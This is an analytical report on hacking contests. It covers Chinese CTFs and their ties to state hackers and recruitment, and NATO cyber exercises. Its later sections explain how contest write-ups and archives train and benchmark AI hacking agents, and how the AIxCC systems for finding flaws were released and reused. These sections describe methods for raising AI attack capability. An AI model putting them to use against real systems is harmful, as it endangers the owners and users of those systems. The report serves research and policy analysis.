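Integrity Tech hosted all of the Robot Hacking Games up to 2021. It claims the format as its intellectual property, although the format began as an imitation of an American contest whose materials are free. The FBI seized the company's botnet in 2024, and the United States sanctioned the company in January 2025. In *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*, the US Treasury Department accused it of providing infrastructure to Flax Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023.

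If the accusation is right, one company both ran the games and supported real attacks. Chinese officials had rejected the earlier accusations as an "unwarranted conclusion", according to Reuters' *US issues cybersecurity sanctions against China's Integrity Technology* (2025). Nothing in the Treasury's description of the attacks suggests that a contest machine took part in them. Flax Typhoon got into networks through publicly known vulnerabilities, so it had little need for a machine that discovers new ones, and it then kept its access with legitimate remote-control software.

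Later research on the company points to training instead. In *Simulation Meets Reality*, Danowski (2025) found that Integrity Tech and two other Chinese firms that the United States has accused of supporting hackers all use cyber ranges to train people in attack and defence. She identified 120 companies that offer such ranges or exercises. Her work supports the view that China's contest industry produces skilled attackers, but it covers human students, not cyber reasoning systems.

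The best evidence of military use would be exploits recovered from an attack that a machine had evidently generated, in a style investigators could match to a system from one of the games. Outsiders would find that match hard to make because the Chinese organisers have released far less about their competing machines than DARPA did. DARPA published every exploit and patch from its final, so anyone can study how Mayhem attacked.

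## What militaries and companies gain from contests and exercises

An army that sponsors a hacking contest might learn a new way to attack, hire the winners, or get to know them. Hiring is fairly easy to show because players' careers are often public. It is harder to show that an institution learned a technique from a contest, because the proof would usually be in its own logs. Personal contacts leave hardly any trace unless somebody leaks a chat or talks about them.

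### China's contests in numbers

Cary and Benincasa found 129 Chinese contests, 54 of which have become annual events: 51 CTFs, two exploit contests and one that combines both. They drew mainly on three websites that list contests, and added some from blogs, social media and the code-sharing site GitHub. They left out contests that a university held only for its own students, so the full number is higher.

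Cary and Benincasa's attendance figures are much rougher, as they acknowledge, because they can't tell when the same person enters more than once. If ten students enter a contest and eight of them return the next year with two newcomers, the data show 20 participants instead of 12. Their total for the ten most popular contests, more than 100,000 a year, therefore counts entries, not people. When an organiser published only the number of teams, they assumed four players in each, and they filled in missing years with the average of the others. They also give two figures for the Wangding Cup's best year, more than 35,000 and more than 50,000, without explaining the difference.

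Much of this activity is educational. China's education ministry sponsors 22 of the contests, compared with 14 for the internet regulator and 13 for the police ministry, according to Dark Reading's *China's Elite Cyber Corps Hone Skills on Virtual Battlefields* (2024). In a 2023 white paper that Cary and Benincasa cite, 63 percent of the Chinese institutions surveyed thought contests were an effective way to train security workers, and 75 percent of colleges paid students who did well. Of the students who compete, 45 percent started in their first year and 32 percent in their second. Dark Reading adds these figures and reports that 77 percent of students compete by the end of their second year, but the figures exclude students who never enter a contest.

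### How Chinese agencies look for recruits

The police ministry's Wangding Cup has the clearest link to a government talent scheme. Cary and Benincasa report that the ministry uses it to identify candidates for its Cybersecurity Thousand Talents Program. Membership shows employers that a recruit is exceptional, and probably brings money too. Some of their evidence is in private documents, and the scheme's benefits are not public. The contest's winners in 2020 included teams from the ministry's own offices as well as from universities, private firms and operators of critical infrastructure.

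The army's Information Engineering University co-hosts the Qiang Wang Cup, and military institutions are often among the 32 finalists. Cary and Benincasa found no formal recruitment scheme there, but they think the army probably recruits there anyway. In their conclusion, they list the contest among the security services' "crucial talent-recruitment pipelines", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

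The Qiang Wang Cup may also supply the army with exploits. Its elite round pays between 20,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $2,800 to $28,000) for each challenge, which is closer to the price of an unpatched flaw than to an ordinary CTF prize. Cary and Benincasa couldn't find out what the challenges involved, so the army may just be paying well for hard puzzles.

Another army-run contest is a better example of an institution gaining a technique, though a defensive one. Since 2018, the Chinese army's Purple Mountain Laboratory has helped host an annual contest in "cyber mimic defence". This technique varies the make-up of a computer system so that attackers can't predict it, and adds redundant parts that help reveal an attack. The laboratory sees each team's approach and can adopt whatever works. Teams from the United States, Japan, Russia and Ukraine entered in the first two years, so foreigners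 were in effect helping to test a defence that the army wanted.

China's Ministry of State Security has used contests to find talent since at least 2016. That year, its 13th Bureau and the education ministry set up the Information Security Ironman Triathlon. The first contest sent 90 students to a closed three-month training camp, after which a "talent committee" recommended students to companies in an industry association. Under the 2024 rules, semi-finalists were to be entered in a National Cybersecurity Talent Database. Cary and Benincasa found so few references to this database that they think it is either a private government list or a project that never got going.

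Leaked files from i-Soon, the contractor that spied on foreign governments and whose staff discussed exploits from the Tianfu Cup, are better evidence because they come from inside the business. i-Soon evidently thought contests were worth paying for. Benincasa (2024) writes in *From Vegas to Chengdu* that the company built a CTF platform to train its employees and started a contest, the Anxun Cup, to attract skilled hackers. In 2023 it was also the main sponsor of a contest run by W&M, a well-known Chinese team.

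But Benincasa also found that the contract hackers exposed by leaks and American indictments had not taken part in the well-known contests. In his account, champions find flaws, government agencies collect them, and contractors use them in attacks. If he is right, Chinese intelligence benefits from China's best contestants without employing them. But players often compete under nicknames, so he could have missed contractors who competed as students.

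### Approaches to players

Real World CTF brings foreign teams to China. Its sponsor, Chaitin, is one of the companies that supply vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security. Cary and Benincasa report that after the first day of the contest, an American student named Matt went to a restaurant near the venue with three other players. When they asked for the bill, a cook told them that two women at the back had already paid. Matt recognised one of them, who had been walking around the contest with a microphone and directing people. After some stilted conversation, the women handed him a scrap of paper with spaces for his phone number, email address and messaging accounts.

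Matt wrote down only an internet phone number. When he checked it at home, somebody had sent an image file. He deleted the number without opening the file.

Cary and Benincasa call this a pitch from Chinese intelligence and think others have likely followed. The story supports only the weaker conclusion that somebody on the contest's staff went to unusual trouble to get a foreign player's contact details. The women offered Matt nothing but dinner and didn't say whom they worked for, and nobody knows what the image contained. If they were recruiters, they were interested in Matt himself, since they apparently didn't ask how his team had solved anything.

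The United States has made a similar accusation about Russia. In April 2021, the Treasury Department sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and said its large conventions served as recruiting events for Russia's security service, the FSB, and its military intelligence agency, the GRU. The company's main convention, Positive Hack Days, includes hacking contests. Positive Technologies called the accusations groundless and said nobody had shown that its research had ever been used unethically.

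The Treasury didn't identify any recruits, so outsiders cannot check its claim. The claim is plausible, since intelligence agencies elsewhere also look for staff at hacker events. Keith Alexander, then director of the US National Security Agency, asked hackers at DEF CON for their help in 2012. Recruiters can also work at a public convention without the organiser's help, so they could have recruited at the events even if the company had no part in it.

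### What a cyber range records

A write-up normally explains only the solution that worked. A cyber range's operator can also record the failed attempts, the time each step took and, with the right logging, the commands that players typed. Cary and Benincasa think attackers could use such records to find ways around common defences.

Integrity Tech supplies the cyber ranges for at least half of the 52 recurring contests that include a capture-the-flag competition, among them the police and army cups. American agencies accused the company of having hijacked internet-connected devices since 2021, and said its botnet had affected more than 260,000 of them by June 2024. The FBI seized the botnet.

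Cary and Benincasa point out that the Wangding and Qiang Wang cups focus on internet-connected devices and on finding vulnerabilities, much like the activities described in the accusation. This similarity is weak evidence that anything passed from the contests to the botnet. Hackers everywhere attack home routers and cameras because owners rarely update them, and Pwn2Own also offers prizes for hacking them. Flax Typhoon relied on publicly known flaws, so it had no obvious need for secret contest records.

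A range's records would be more valuable if the range closely copied systems that an attacker wanted to enter. In some Chinese contests for particular industries, teams attack physical industrial equipment. A foreign factory might use the same equipment, and a record of 50 teams attacking that equipment would show which approaches usually fail. There is no public evidence that Integrity Tech or anyone else has used a range's records in this way.

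The company's commercial gains are easier to establish. It has 20.4 percent of China's cybersecurity training market, the largest share of any firm, according to Benincasa's article for the British defence think tank RUSI, *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*. He argues that a firm with real customers can support state hacking for longer and with more resources than a front company can. Contests may therefore have helped the botnet's operators by bringing customers to their employer and showing it which players to hire.

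### From contest teams to companies

In 2014 the Chinese group Keen Team won at Pwn2Own, and its members started GeekPwn, a Chinese contest modelled on Pwn2Own. Chinese manufacturers often refused to take part in such contests because they feared embarrassment, and some hackers tried to disrupt the first GeekPwn. Cary and Benincasa note that by 2021 winners had to explain the flaw and their method to the organisers in detail before collecting their prize. The organisers promised to keep this information private. They therefore received complete techniques in exchange for the prize, which makes exploit contests the clearest case of a company gaining techniques as well as people. GeekPwn moved to Singapore in 2023 as GeekCon.

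Blue Lotus, a student team from Tsinghua University, became the first Chinese team to reach the DEF CON finals in 2013. It then created a contest with the search company Baidu and founded the XCTF League, whose 2024 qualifying rounds attracted 2,987 teams. The league's organiser, Cyber Peace, is one of the two main suppliers of cyber ranges in China, and Benincasa lists it among the companies founded by retired players. Baidu, Tencent and Qihoo 360 sponsored contests, hired successful players and in some cases bought whole teams.

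These companies seem to have gained mainly people rather than techniques. Benincasa examined reports of flaws in Microsoft and Apple software and Google's Android. Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the reports between 2017 and 2023, and a few of them accounted for most of these. Guang Gong found nearly all the Android flaws reported by one Qihoo 360 team, and Mingjian Zhou contributed to more than 60 percent of those reported by another.

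Qihoo 360's reports to Android fell after Zinuo Han left, just as reports from Yuki Chen's old team fell steeply after his departure. Han later joined the phone maker OPPO, which had become the largest Chinese contributor to Android by the end of 2023, as Benincasa describes in War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. Another Qihoo researcher, Peng Zhiniang, moved to the security company Sangfor in late 2020. Sangfor's reports to Microsoft then rose sharply, and it came third at the 2023 Tianfu Cup.

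Qihoo 360's decline may have causes other than a failure to absorb these researchers' techniques. The United States had imposed sanctions on the company, and Benincasa thinks they probably reduced its reports. Several of Chen's colleagues also left with him, and a report may name one person for work that several people did. But sanctions on Qihoo 360 can't explain why its former employees' new companies improved so quickly.

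A company that hires a contest champion may find that he refuses to carry out attacks. In 2021 the Chinese online retailer Pinduoduo dismissed its head of security, Qidan He, who had become famous at Pwn2Own, reportedly because he refused to carry out attacks for it. Prominent Chinese hackers publicly supported him. According to information that emerged in 2023, Pinduoduo had assembled about 100 engineers and product managers to look for flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on users. The company could apparently do this without its most famous hacker, which fits the argument that organisation matters more than individual talent.

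Carnegie Mellon University's student team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), is a close American counterpart to Blue Lotus. In August 2025 it won the DEF CON CTF for the ninth time in 13 years (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025). David Brumley, who advised the team, co-founded ForAllSecure, the maker of Mayhem. Brian Pak, who helped start PPP as a student, later founded the security company Theori and recruited former teammates. These careers look much like those of Blue Lotus's players, and they show that contests can produce companies with military customers even when no government ministry runs the contests.

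Contacts made through hacking have helped Chinese state hackers, but the best evidence for this comes from a generation that grew up before China had many contests. In RUSI's article, Benincasa traces 40 influential members of the patriotic hacker groups that formed online in the late 1990s. One of them, Cai Jingjing, now heads Integrity Tech, and two others lead i-Soon. Many of those who later worked on state operations knew one another, and Benincasa found that their friendships influenced how people and tools moved between hacking groups. This supports Cary and Benincasa's claim that a hacker can borrow a tool from a friend, but it also suggests that hackers can make such friends without contests.

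### What Locked Shields teaches

Locked Shields, the world's largest live cyber defence exercise, had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence runs it from Tallinn, Estonia. Its blue teams protect simulated power grids, military systems and other networks. In 2025 they guarded more than 8,000 systems against more than 8,000 attacks, SecurityWeek reported. Teams earn points for stopping attacks, keeping services running, and doing forensic and legal work, so most participants practise defence and crisis management.

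The red team is much smaller, and its members probably learn more about attacking. Arik, Venables and Ottis interviewed its leader in 2022 for *The Optimal Organisational Structure for Cyber Operations based on Exercise Lessons*. He screened candidates, held a two-day workshop and divided the team into groups that specialised in networks, web applications or users' own computers. He also expected members to be able to build their own tools. A red-team member therefore works for days beside skilled attackers from other countries and can see how they work.

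The nine national blue teams that Arik and colleagues examined had 80 people on average, some of them from banks, energy companies, the police and universities. A wide mix of organisations didn't guarantee success. Of two teams that each drew members from 25 organisations, one finished in the top ten and the other in the bottom third.

Nations learn less from one another at Locked Shields than its size suggests. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger explained in *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2022) that the organisers wanted blue teams to cooperate from the start, and early exercises offered extra points for it. But the organisers found it hard to measure cooperation meaningfully or to reconcile it with a contest that only one team could win. Smeets also reviewed the exercise's development and achievements in a paper for NATO CCDCOE's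 *14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2022).

Arik and colleagues found that one top-ten team left its strategy and tools out of its 2022 report. Allies may be willing to defend one another but still prefer to keep their methods secret, just as DEF CON players gave up points to hide their attacks.

The organisers have since changed the format. In 2025 the 41 nations formed 17 multinational teams, and the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration, according to NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). For the 2026 exercise, NATO's own team joined with Norway and Iceland and held workshops beforehand so that members could learn from each other. The team's leader told NCIA, NATO's communications agency, that the exercise had become a "cooperative model". Countries on the same team now have reason to share what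 they know with each other, but they still compete with the other teams.

Nobody has properly measured how much participants learn. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that studied Locked Shields and its sister exercise Crossed Swords, says the evidence of learning is often anecdotal. A team's score is a poor measure of learning, because a team can score well by bringing people who were already skilled.

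### Crossed Swords and training for attack

Crossed Swords is the NATO centre's exercise for attackers. In 2019 it had just over 100 participants from 21 countries and trained specialists for the Locked Shields red team, according to Cowan's *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (2019). By 2025 it had grown to 240 participants from about 40 nations, who practised a full range of offensive operations as well as defence, according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025). The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, said at the opening that cyberspace now required a "wartime mentality", including strong offensive capabilities.

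Arik and colleagues found that most Crossed Swords participants come as individuals and have never worked together. Methods can pass between countries more easily there than at Locked Shields, since the people sitting next to each other usually work for different governments. The National Guard (2025), which sent members of an American cyber unit, said participants shared tactics and procedures, but it didn't identify any technique that one country had taken from another. NATO has no offensive cyber forces of its own and relies on members to volunteer theirs, so participants take what they learn back to their own countries.

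Unlike ordinary CTFs, the exercise also trains commanders. In 2025, participants were organised around two headquarters for fictional countries. In 2022, the headquarters staff had to plan attacks and defence with naval and air units and take legal advice. This gave them practice in the organisational work that Smeets considers scarce. But the staff had been assembled only for the exercise, and Arik and colleagues found that participants needed help connecting the technical work with wider military plans.

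An exercise that lasts a few days can also give officers the wrong idea of how long a real operation takes. Smeets and Achberger point out that attackers may install a backdoor and wait many months before using it for anything destructive. An exercise can't easily reproduce that wait, or test whether a command can keep the same people on one target for a year.

Companies use the exercises to build relationships with armed forces. More than 25 industry partners helped prepare Locked Shields in 2025. Later that year, Crossed Swords included private companies in planning the response to an attack for the first time, according to mnemonic, a security company that took part. Participating companies learn which officers to call in a crisis and may meet future customers. The exercises also show officers what the companies can do.

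Smeets and Achberger note that organisers can also log what each team does during an exercise and study it afterwards, though the data are not always easy to interpret. In a 2022 conference paper, researchers used Locked Shields to address a problem with machine-learning systems that detect intruders, which work less well when their training data are out of date.

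## How contest records and released tools feed AI hacking systems

Contest records can also help AI systems learn to attack. Researchers have trained AI agents on write-ups that players publish and old contest problems that universities archive. Developers also test their agents on old problems. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required its finalists to release their complete systems for finding and patching flaws.

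### Turning write-ups into training examples

A language model can learn to work as an agent from transcripts of an agent solving problems. In each transcript, or run, the agent repeatedly explains its next step, issues a command and reads the output, until it has the flag. During training, the model receives the run up to some point and predicts what the agent wrote next. The training program then adjusts the model to make the agent's actual words more likely. After many adjustments, the model tends to approach new problems much as the agent did.

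Write-ups rarely include every failed attempt or all of the computer's output, and organisers have often switched off the servers that players attacked. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got around this by having two copies of a language model act out each problem. One copy played the contestant and was given only what a contestant would have seen. The other simulated the computer, using the write-up and the correct flag to invent plausible output for each command and to give a short hint when the first copy got stuck.

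The team, at Amazon's cloud-computing company, used 6,188 write-ups from CTFtime, covering 4,610 problems from 543 contests. It kept only runs in which the player found the right flag and broadly followed the write-up, then removed very long runs, leaving 9,464. The player seldom found a flag without hints, so the write-ups supplied knowledge it lacked.

The same researchers then built CTF-Dojo, in which agents attack working copies of old problems. They took 658 problems from pwn.college, an archive developed by Arizona State University (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). Setting up one problem can take an expert an hour, but a language model wrote the necessary files in half a second on average.

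Two models attempted the problems. The researchers kept at most two successful runs for each problem, 486 in total. Where they could find a write-up, they showed it to the model as a hint and deleted it from the run afterwards. In a separate comparison of six models, such hints raised the average number of problems solved from 168 to 217.

### How much the training helped

Both projects trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. They tested the trained models on InterCode-CTF, which uses problems from the school contest picoCTF; NYU CTF Bench, from the university contest CSAW; and Cybench, from four professional contests. The table shows how many problems the largest size solved, converted from the published percentages.

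| Test | Problems | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 9 | 26 | 20 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| All three | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

The trained models came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024 that scored 37.2 percent. CTF-Dojo achieved almost as much as Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth of the runs, which suggests that working problems provide much better training data than write-ups alone. The gain on professional problems was only five flags, too few to conclude much about difficult attacks.

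The variety of contest material seems to have mattered. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the middle-sized model on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero problems, it solved 58.2 percent of the school problems, slightly fewer than before training, so learning the format of a run was evidently not enough. When they trained it on all the Cyber-Zero problems, it solved 73.6 percent.

They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to repair software. It averaged 12.7 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for a general model of the same size. After training on contest runs, it averaged 26.3 percent. The researchers concluded that programming skills do not carry over to hacking. But the smaller version of the repair model often failed even to follow instructions, so the low score may have more to do with how its makers trained it. Nobody in either project trained a model on an equal amount of security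 material from outside contests, which would have been a fairer comparison.

All three tests consist of contest problems, so the gains don't prove that the models got better at breaking into real systems. The researchers excluded from training any problems they knew to be in the tests, so the models did improve on problems they hadn't practised. In both papers, the researchers acknowledge that their methods could make it easier to build AI for attack as well as defence.

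Later projects use far more data. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports training on 164,269 checked runs. CTF problems were one source, alongside programming tasks, device software and real vulnerabilities.

An agent can also look up write-ups while it works, without extra training. One such system, CRAKEN, did better on NYU CTF Bench as a result, according to a survey of earlier research in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

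### Old contest problems as tests

A flag is easy to check, so a developer can give an agent hundreds of old problems and count the flags it finds without asking an expert to judge each answer. Zhuo and colleagues call CTFs the "de facto standard" for assessing how well AI models reason about hacking. They cut the time to run more than 300 problems from between one and three days to under five hours.

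Developers can use quick results to choose training data. If a change helps the agent find more flags, they keep it. Zhuo and colleagues found, for example, that using three runs per write-up instead of one raised the middle-sized model's score on the university problems from 5.7 to 9.9 percent. Contests can therefore help developers build better hacking agents even if they never train on a write-up.

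But these scores can be misleading. Zhuo and colleagues found faults in about 6 percent of the test problems, and 17 problems wouldn't run even after repairs. Published solutions are a more serious difficulty, because language models are trained on internet text that may include them. A model that has memorized the flag, or just the unusual step that leads to it, will look better at hacking than it is.

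The CTF-Dojo hint experiment suggests how large this effect could be. With write-ups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from solving 36.2 percent of the 658 problems to 46.4 percent, a gain of about 67 problems. Only 150 problems had a matching write-up. If the hints made no difference to the others, the gain equals nearly half of those 150. That is probably an upper limit on the effect of leaked solutions, because a model can use more of a write-up it is given than of one it partly memorized in training.

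Human entrants can raise the same doubt. At contests for teams assisted by AI, Xi and colleagues rejected entries in which a script made several correct calculations and then printed a flag that those calculations hadn't produced. The judges couldn't tell whether the team had found the flag in a published solution.

Cyber-Zero left out write-ups from contests that appeared in its tests, and CTF-Dojo removed three overlapping problems. Neither step could remove any test material Qwen had read in its earlier training. That material would affect the model's scores both before and after the extra training, so the improvement is more trustworthy than either score alone.

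The 2025 scores are also a poor measure of what current models can do. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reports big improvements even among cheaper models. Evaluators now build whole cyber ranges as tests, but these don't stay difficult for long either. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest range that Britain's AI Security Institute has built.

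### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source programs, unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where each had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the contest's records and the finalists' code, reports that the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. For the scored challenges, the organisers had planted 63 flaws across 24 programs, including the network analyser Wireshark.

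A team could earn up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a patch. It could earn up to seven more for correctly linking the two in a report, but lost points if it linked them wrongly. Slow answers earned less, and many wrong answers reduced a team's score. Trail of Bits explained in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that a team could also use its proofs to defeat a rival's patches. This made it risky to submit a patch that stopped one crash but left the flaw open to another input.

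Most finalists combined language models with fuzzing, which Mechanical Phish had used in 2016 to search for crashes by trial and error. Fuzzing works poorly when inputs must follow strict rules, as PDF files do, because random changes usually make them invalid. In six systems, a language model read the program's code and wrote a script to generate suitable inputs for the fuzzer. In five, a model also tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw.

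To repair a flaw, a system gave a language model the crash report and let it search the code for the cause. When the model proposed a patch, the system rebuilt the program and checked that the input that had triggered the crash no longer did so. Most systems also ran the program's own tests. If a check failed, the model tried again.

### Two sets of results

DARPA reports that the finalists found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent. Carney's slides from the prize-giving, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave 77 and 61 percent, which Axios repeated. The percentages differ only because the slides counted 70 planted flaws, a number the organisers later corrected to 63.

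| | On the slides | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Flaws patched | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

The finalists patched 43 of the 63 flaws, or 68 percent, though DARPA still describes that figure on its page as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. The teams found 54 flaws and patched about 80 percent of those. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

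The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste writes that engineers later reproduced 27. The later totals are probably higher because checking continued after the final. Not all of the 27 were security problems, because some developers expect certain inputs to cause errors in their programs.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Two leading systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing.

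The researchers also ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two fairly simple AI agents could each patch about half. The researchers say a system that applied these existing methods reliably would have finished in the top three. But six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, mostly because they used language models. The released systems therefore gave attackers something new, though less than the 86 percent figure suggests.

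### Which parts an attacker could use

Finding a flaw helps an attacker as much as a defender. Proving that it can be triggered also helps both sides, because each needs to know which suspicious code is really vulnerable. According to DARPA, the finalists spent an average of about $152 per successful task, which many criminals could afford.

An attacker who finds a crash still has to turn it into control of the program. The Cyber Grand Challenge required its machines to do this, but the AI Cyber Challenge did not reward it. Its finalists' systems were also built for source code, so they are much less useful against products whose makers keep the code private.

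The systems were particularly good at finding flaws in recent changes to a program, which made up 15 of the 22 flaws that finalists found and ordinary fuzzing missed. Developers can use this ability to check new code before release, but attackers could probably also use it to work out from a security fix how to attack computers that haven't installed the fix yet.

Patching, by contrast, is of little use to an attacker. DARPA's scoring heavily favoured it, but patches were less dependable than proofs that a flaw exists. A machine can check such a proof on its own by running it and seeing whether the program crashes. A patch can stop the crash and pass every test while leaving the cause in place or breaking something else.

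Zhang and colleagues report that even the two highest-scoring teams got 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers checked 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20 to 40 percent of them wrong, although all had passed automatic checks. Defenders therefore still need a person to review patches, while an attacker with a working proof can go straight to the next step.

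### Reuse since the release

To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems, according to DARPA (2024). *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, adds that finalists received support to turn their systems into commercial products. The code was public soon after the final, but more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each had been designed for the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines.

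Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs AI hacking systems on an ordinary server. They adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding components, which took between one and about four working days each, and barely changed the methods. On a single machine, with a $50 language-model budget for each search, Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. Several of the researchers came from Georgia Tech, which had helped build Atlantis, so outsiders would probably have needed longer to adapt the components. But anyone can now download the adapted versions too.

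The finalists have reused their systems widely:

- FuzzingBrain, the team that came fourth, reports 62 new flaws in 26 projects, of which developers have confirmed 43 and patched 36.
- Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP.
- The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related software, and 10 zero-days in other programs.

Woeste reports the last two results. DARPA also paid finalists to use their systems on important software after the contest. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count some flaws twice.

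This is good evidence that the contest helped defenders, because developers have already patched many of the flaws. But all of it concerns teams that took part, which had strong reasons to announce their successes. An attacker who used the same code would keep quiet, so the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Newer models may also be making the contest systems less important. In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Engineers using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). An attacker with a model that strong might have little need for the contest systems from 2025.

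### Agent designs anyone can copy

A contest can also spread ways of using AI that people can copy without downloading anything. Xi and colleagues studied contests held at CSAW between 2023 and 2025, in which teams used language models to solve CTF problems. In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days to solve 16 problems. The 17 teams whose members directed the model themselves solved 2.7 on average, compared with 5.5 for the two teams that left the work to an agent and 7.7 for the three that mixed the approaches. The researchers warn that the more automated teams may have done better because they were more experienced. There were also only five such teams, too few for a firm conclusion.

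The designs were mostly simple. Of 18 beginner teams, 17 used a single agent that tried something, read the result and tried again. All 18 added protections against getting stuck, such as strict formats for commands or limits on repeating the same step. Ten gave the agent a checklist, and seven had it keep notes or summaries to keep track during long attempts. One design from the expert contest was more elaborate. An agent sorted each problem by type and passed it to a manager agent, which assigned parts of the work to specialist agents and had another agent review their scripts.

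Some teams were also careful about how they questioned the model. One asked it to list likely flaws and suggest several plans, then chose a plan and tested it. Another asked for only one step at a time and reported each result before asking for the next. These habits were uncommon. In 29 of 48 conversations, participants mostly just asked for answers and let the model direct the work.

Retries, notes and checklists are common in agents built for other work, so students probably learned these methods through the contest rather than inventing them there. The contest's records could be more valuable to developers than the methods. Teams had to submit full conversations, or their agents' complete runs and code, including failed attempts. The Cyber-Zero researchers had to simulate such runs with two language models. If contest organisers published the real runs, developers could train agents on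 them directly.

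## Whether contests speed up AI attack capability or only reveal it

Contest records can make a particular AI model better at hacking, but that doesn't show whether AI attack capability would have arrived as soon without contests. Answering that requires a comparison with a world that never had CTFs, where model makers would have trained on ordinary code and published security research, and engineers would have had no event to build agents for. Contests would have sped things up a great deal if that world had reached today's agents a year later than ours, but would only have shown how far AI had got if it had reached them in the same month.

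Contests could speed up work on one part of an AI agent more than the other. An agent combines a language model, which does the reasoning, with software that developers call a scaffold, which lets the model run tools, stores its notes and controls when it tries again. A few people can build a better scaffold in weeks, so a contest with a deadline and a prize could easily speed up their work. A leading language model takes a large company months and enormous sums to train, mostly for customers who have no interest in hacking.

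### AI agents in live contests

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, entered AI agents in two large CTFs in 2025. In the first, AI vs. Humans, six AI teams and about 150 human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 problems that involved breaking codes and working out how unfamiliar programs behave. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, four agents solved 19 of the 20, and the best AI team finished in the top five percent.

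That five percent figure makes the result look a little better than it was. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) ranks the best AI team 20th of 403, a total that apparently includes many teams that registered but never played. Among the 150 or so human teams that The Decoder counted, 20th place would be in about the top 13 percent.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, drew nearly 18,000 human players. Many of its 62 problems required connecting to another machine, which most of the agents' makers had not prepared for. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 problems and came 859th, which put it in the top 10 percent of all teams but the top 21 percent of active ones. The agents had about an even chance of solving a problem that took the leading human teams 78 minutes.

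In October 2025, Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI, entered it in a harder contest, a 48-hour competition on industrial control systems that the security firm Dragos ran for more than 1,000 teams. CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours and came sixth, although its makers stopped it after 24 hours. It solved 32 of the 34 problems, and three human teams solved 33.

Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors, who work for the company, stress that CAI reached 10,000 points 37 percent faster than the average of the top five teams. But the quickest human team was only ten minutes behind it. People fetched the problems, submitted the flags and gave CAI occasional guidance. CAI also took every hint the organisers offered, and the company's comparison leaves out the points deducted for them.

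For their field study *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 problems that nobody could have seen before. They recorded how 41 of the 95 players worked with an AI assistant. Separately, they gave the same problems to four agent designs, each running on three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. However, the human field was inexperienced, and 17 of the 41 players in the study had never entered a CTF.

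Many of those players got little from their assistant because they gave it vague instructions or left out details it needed. The agents avoided this problem by writing their own instructions. This suggests that contests between people and AI partly measure how well people use AI, and that assisted players' scores can understate what the model could do.

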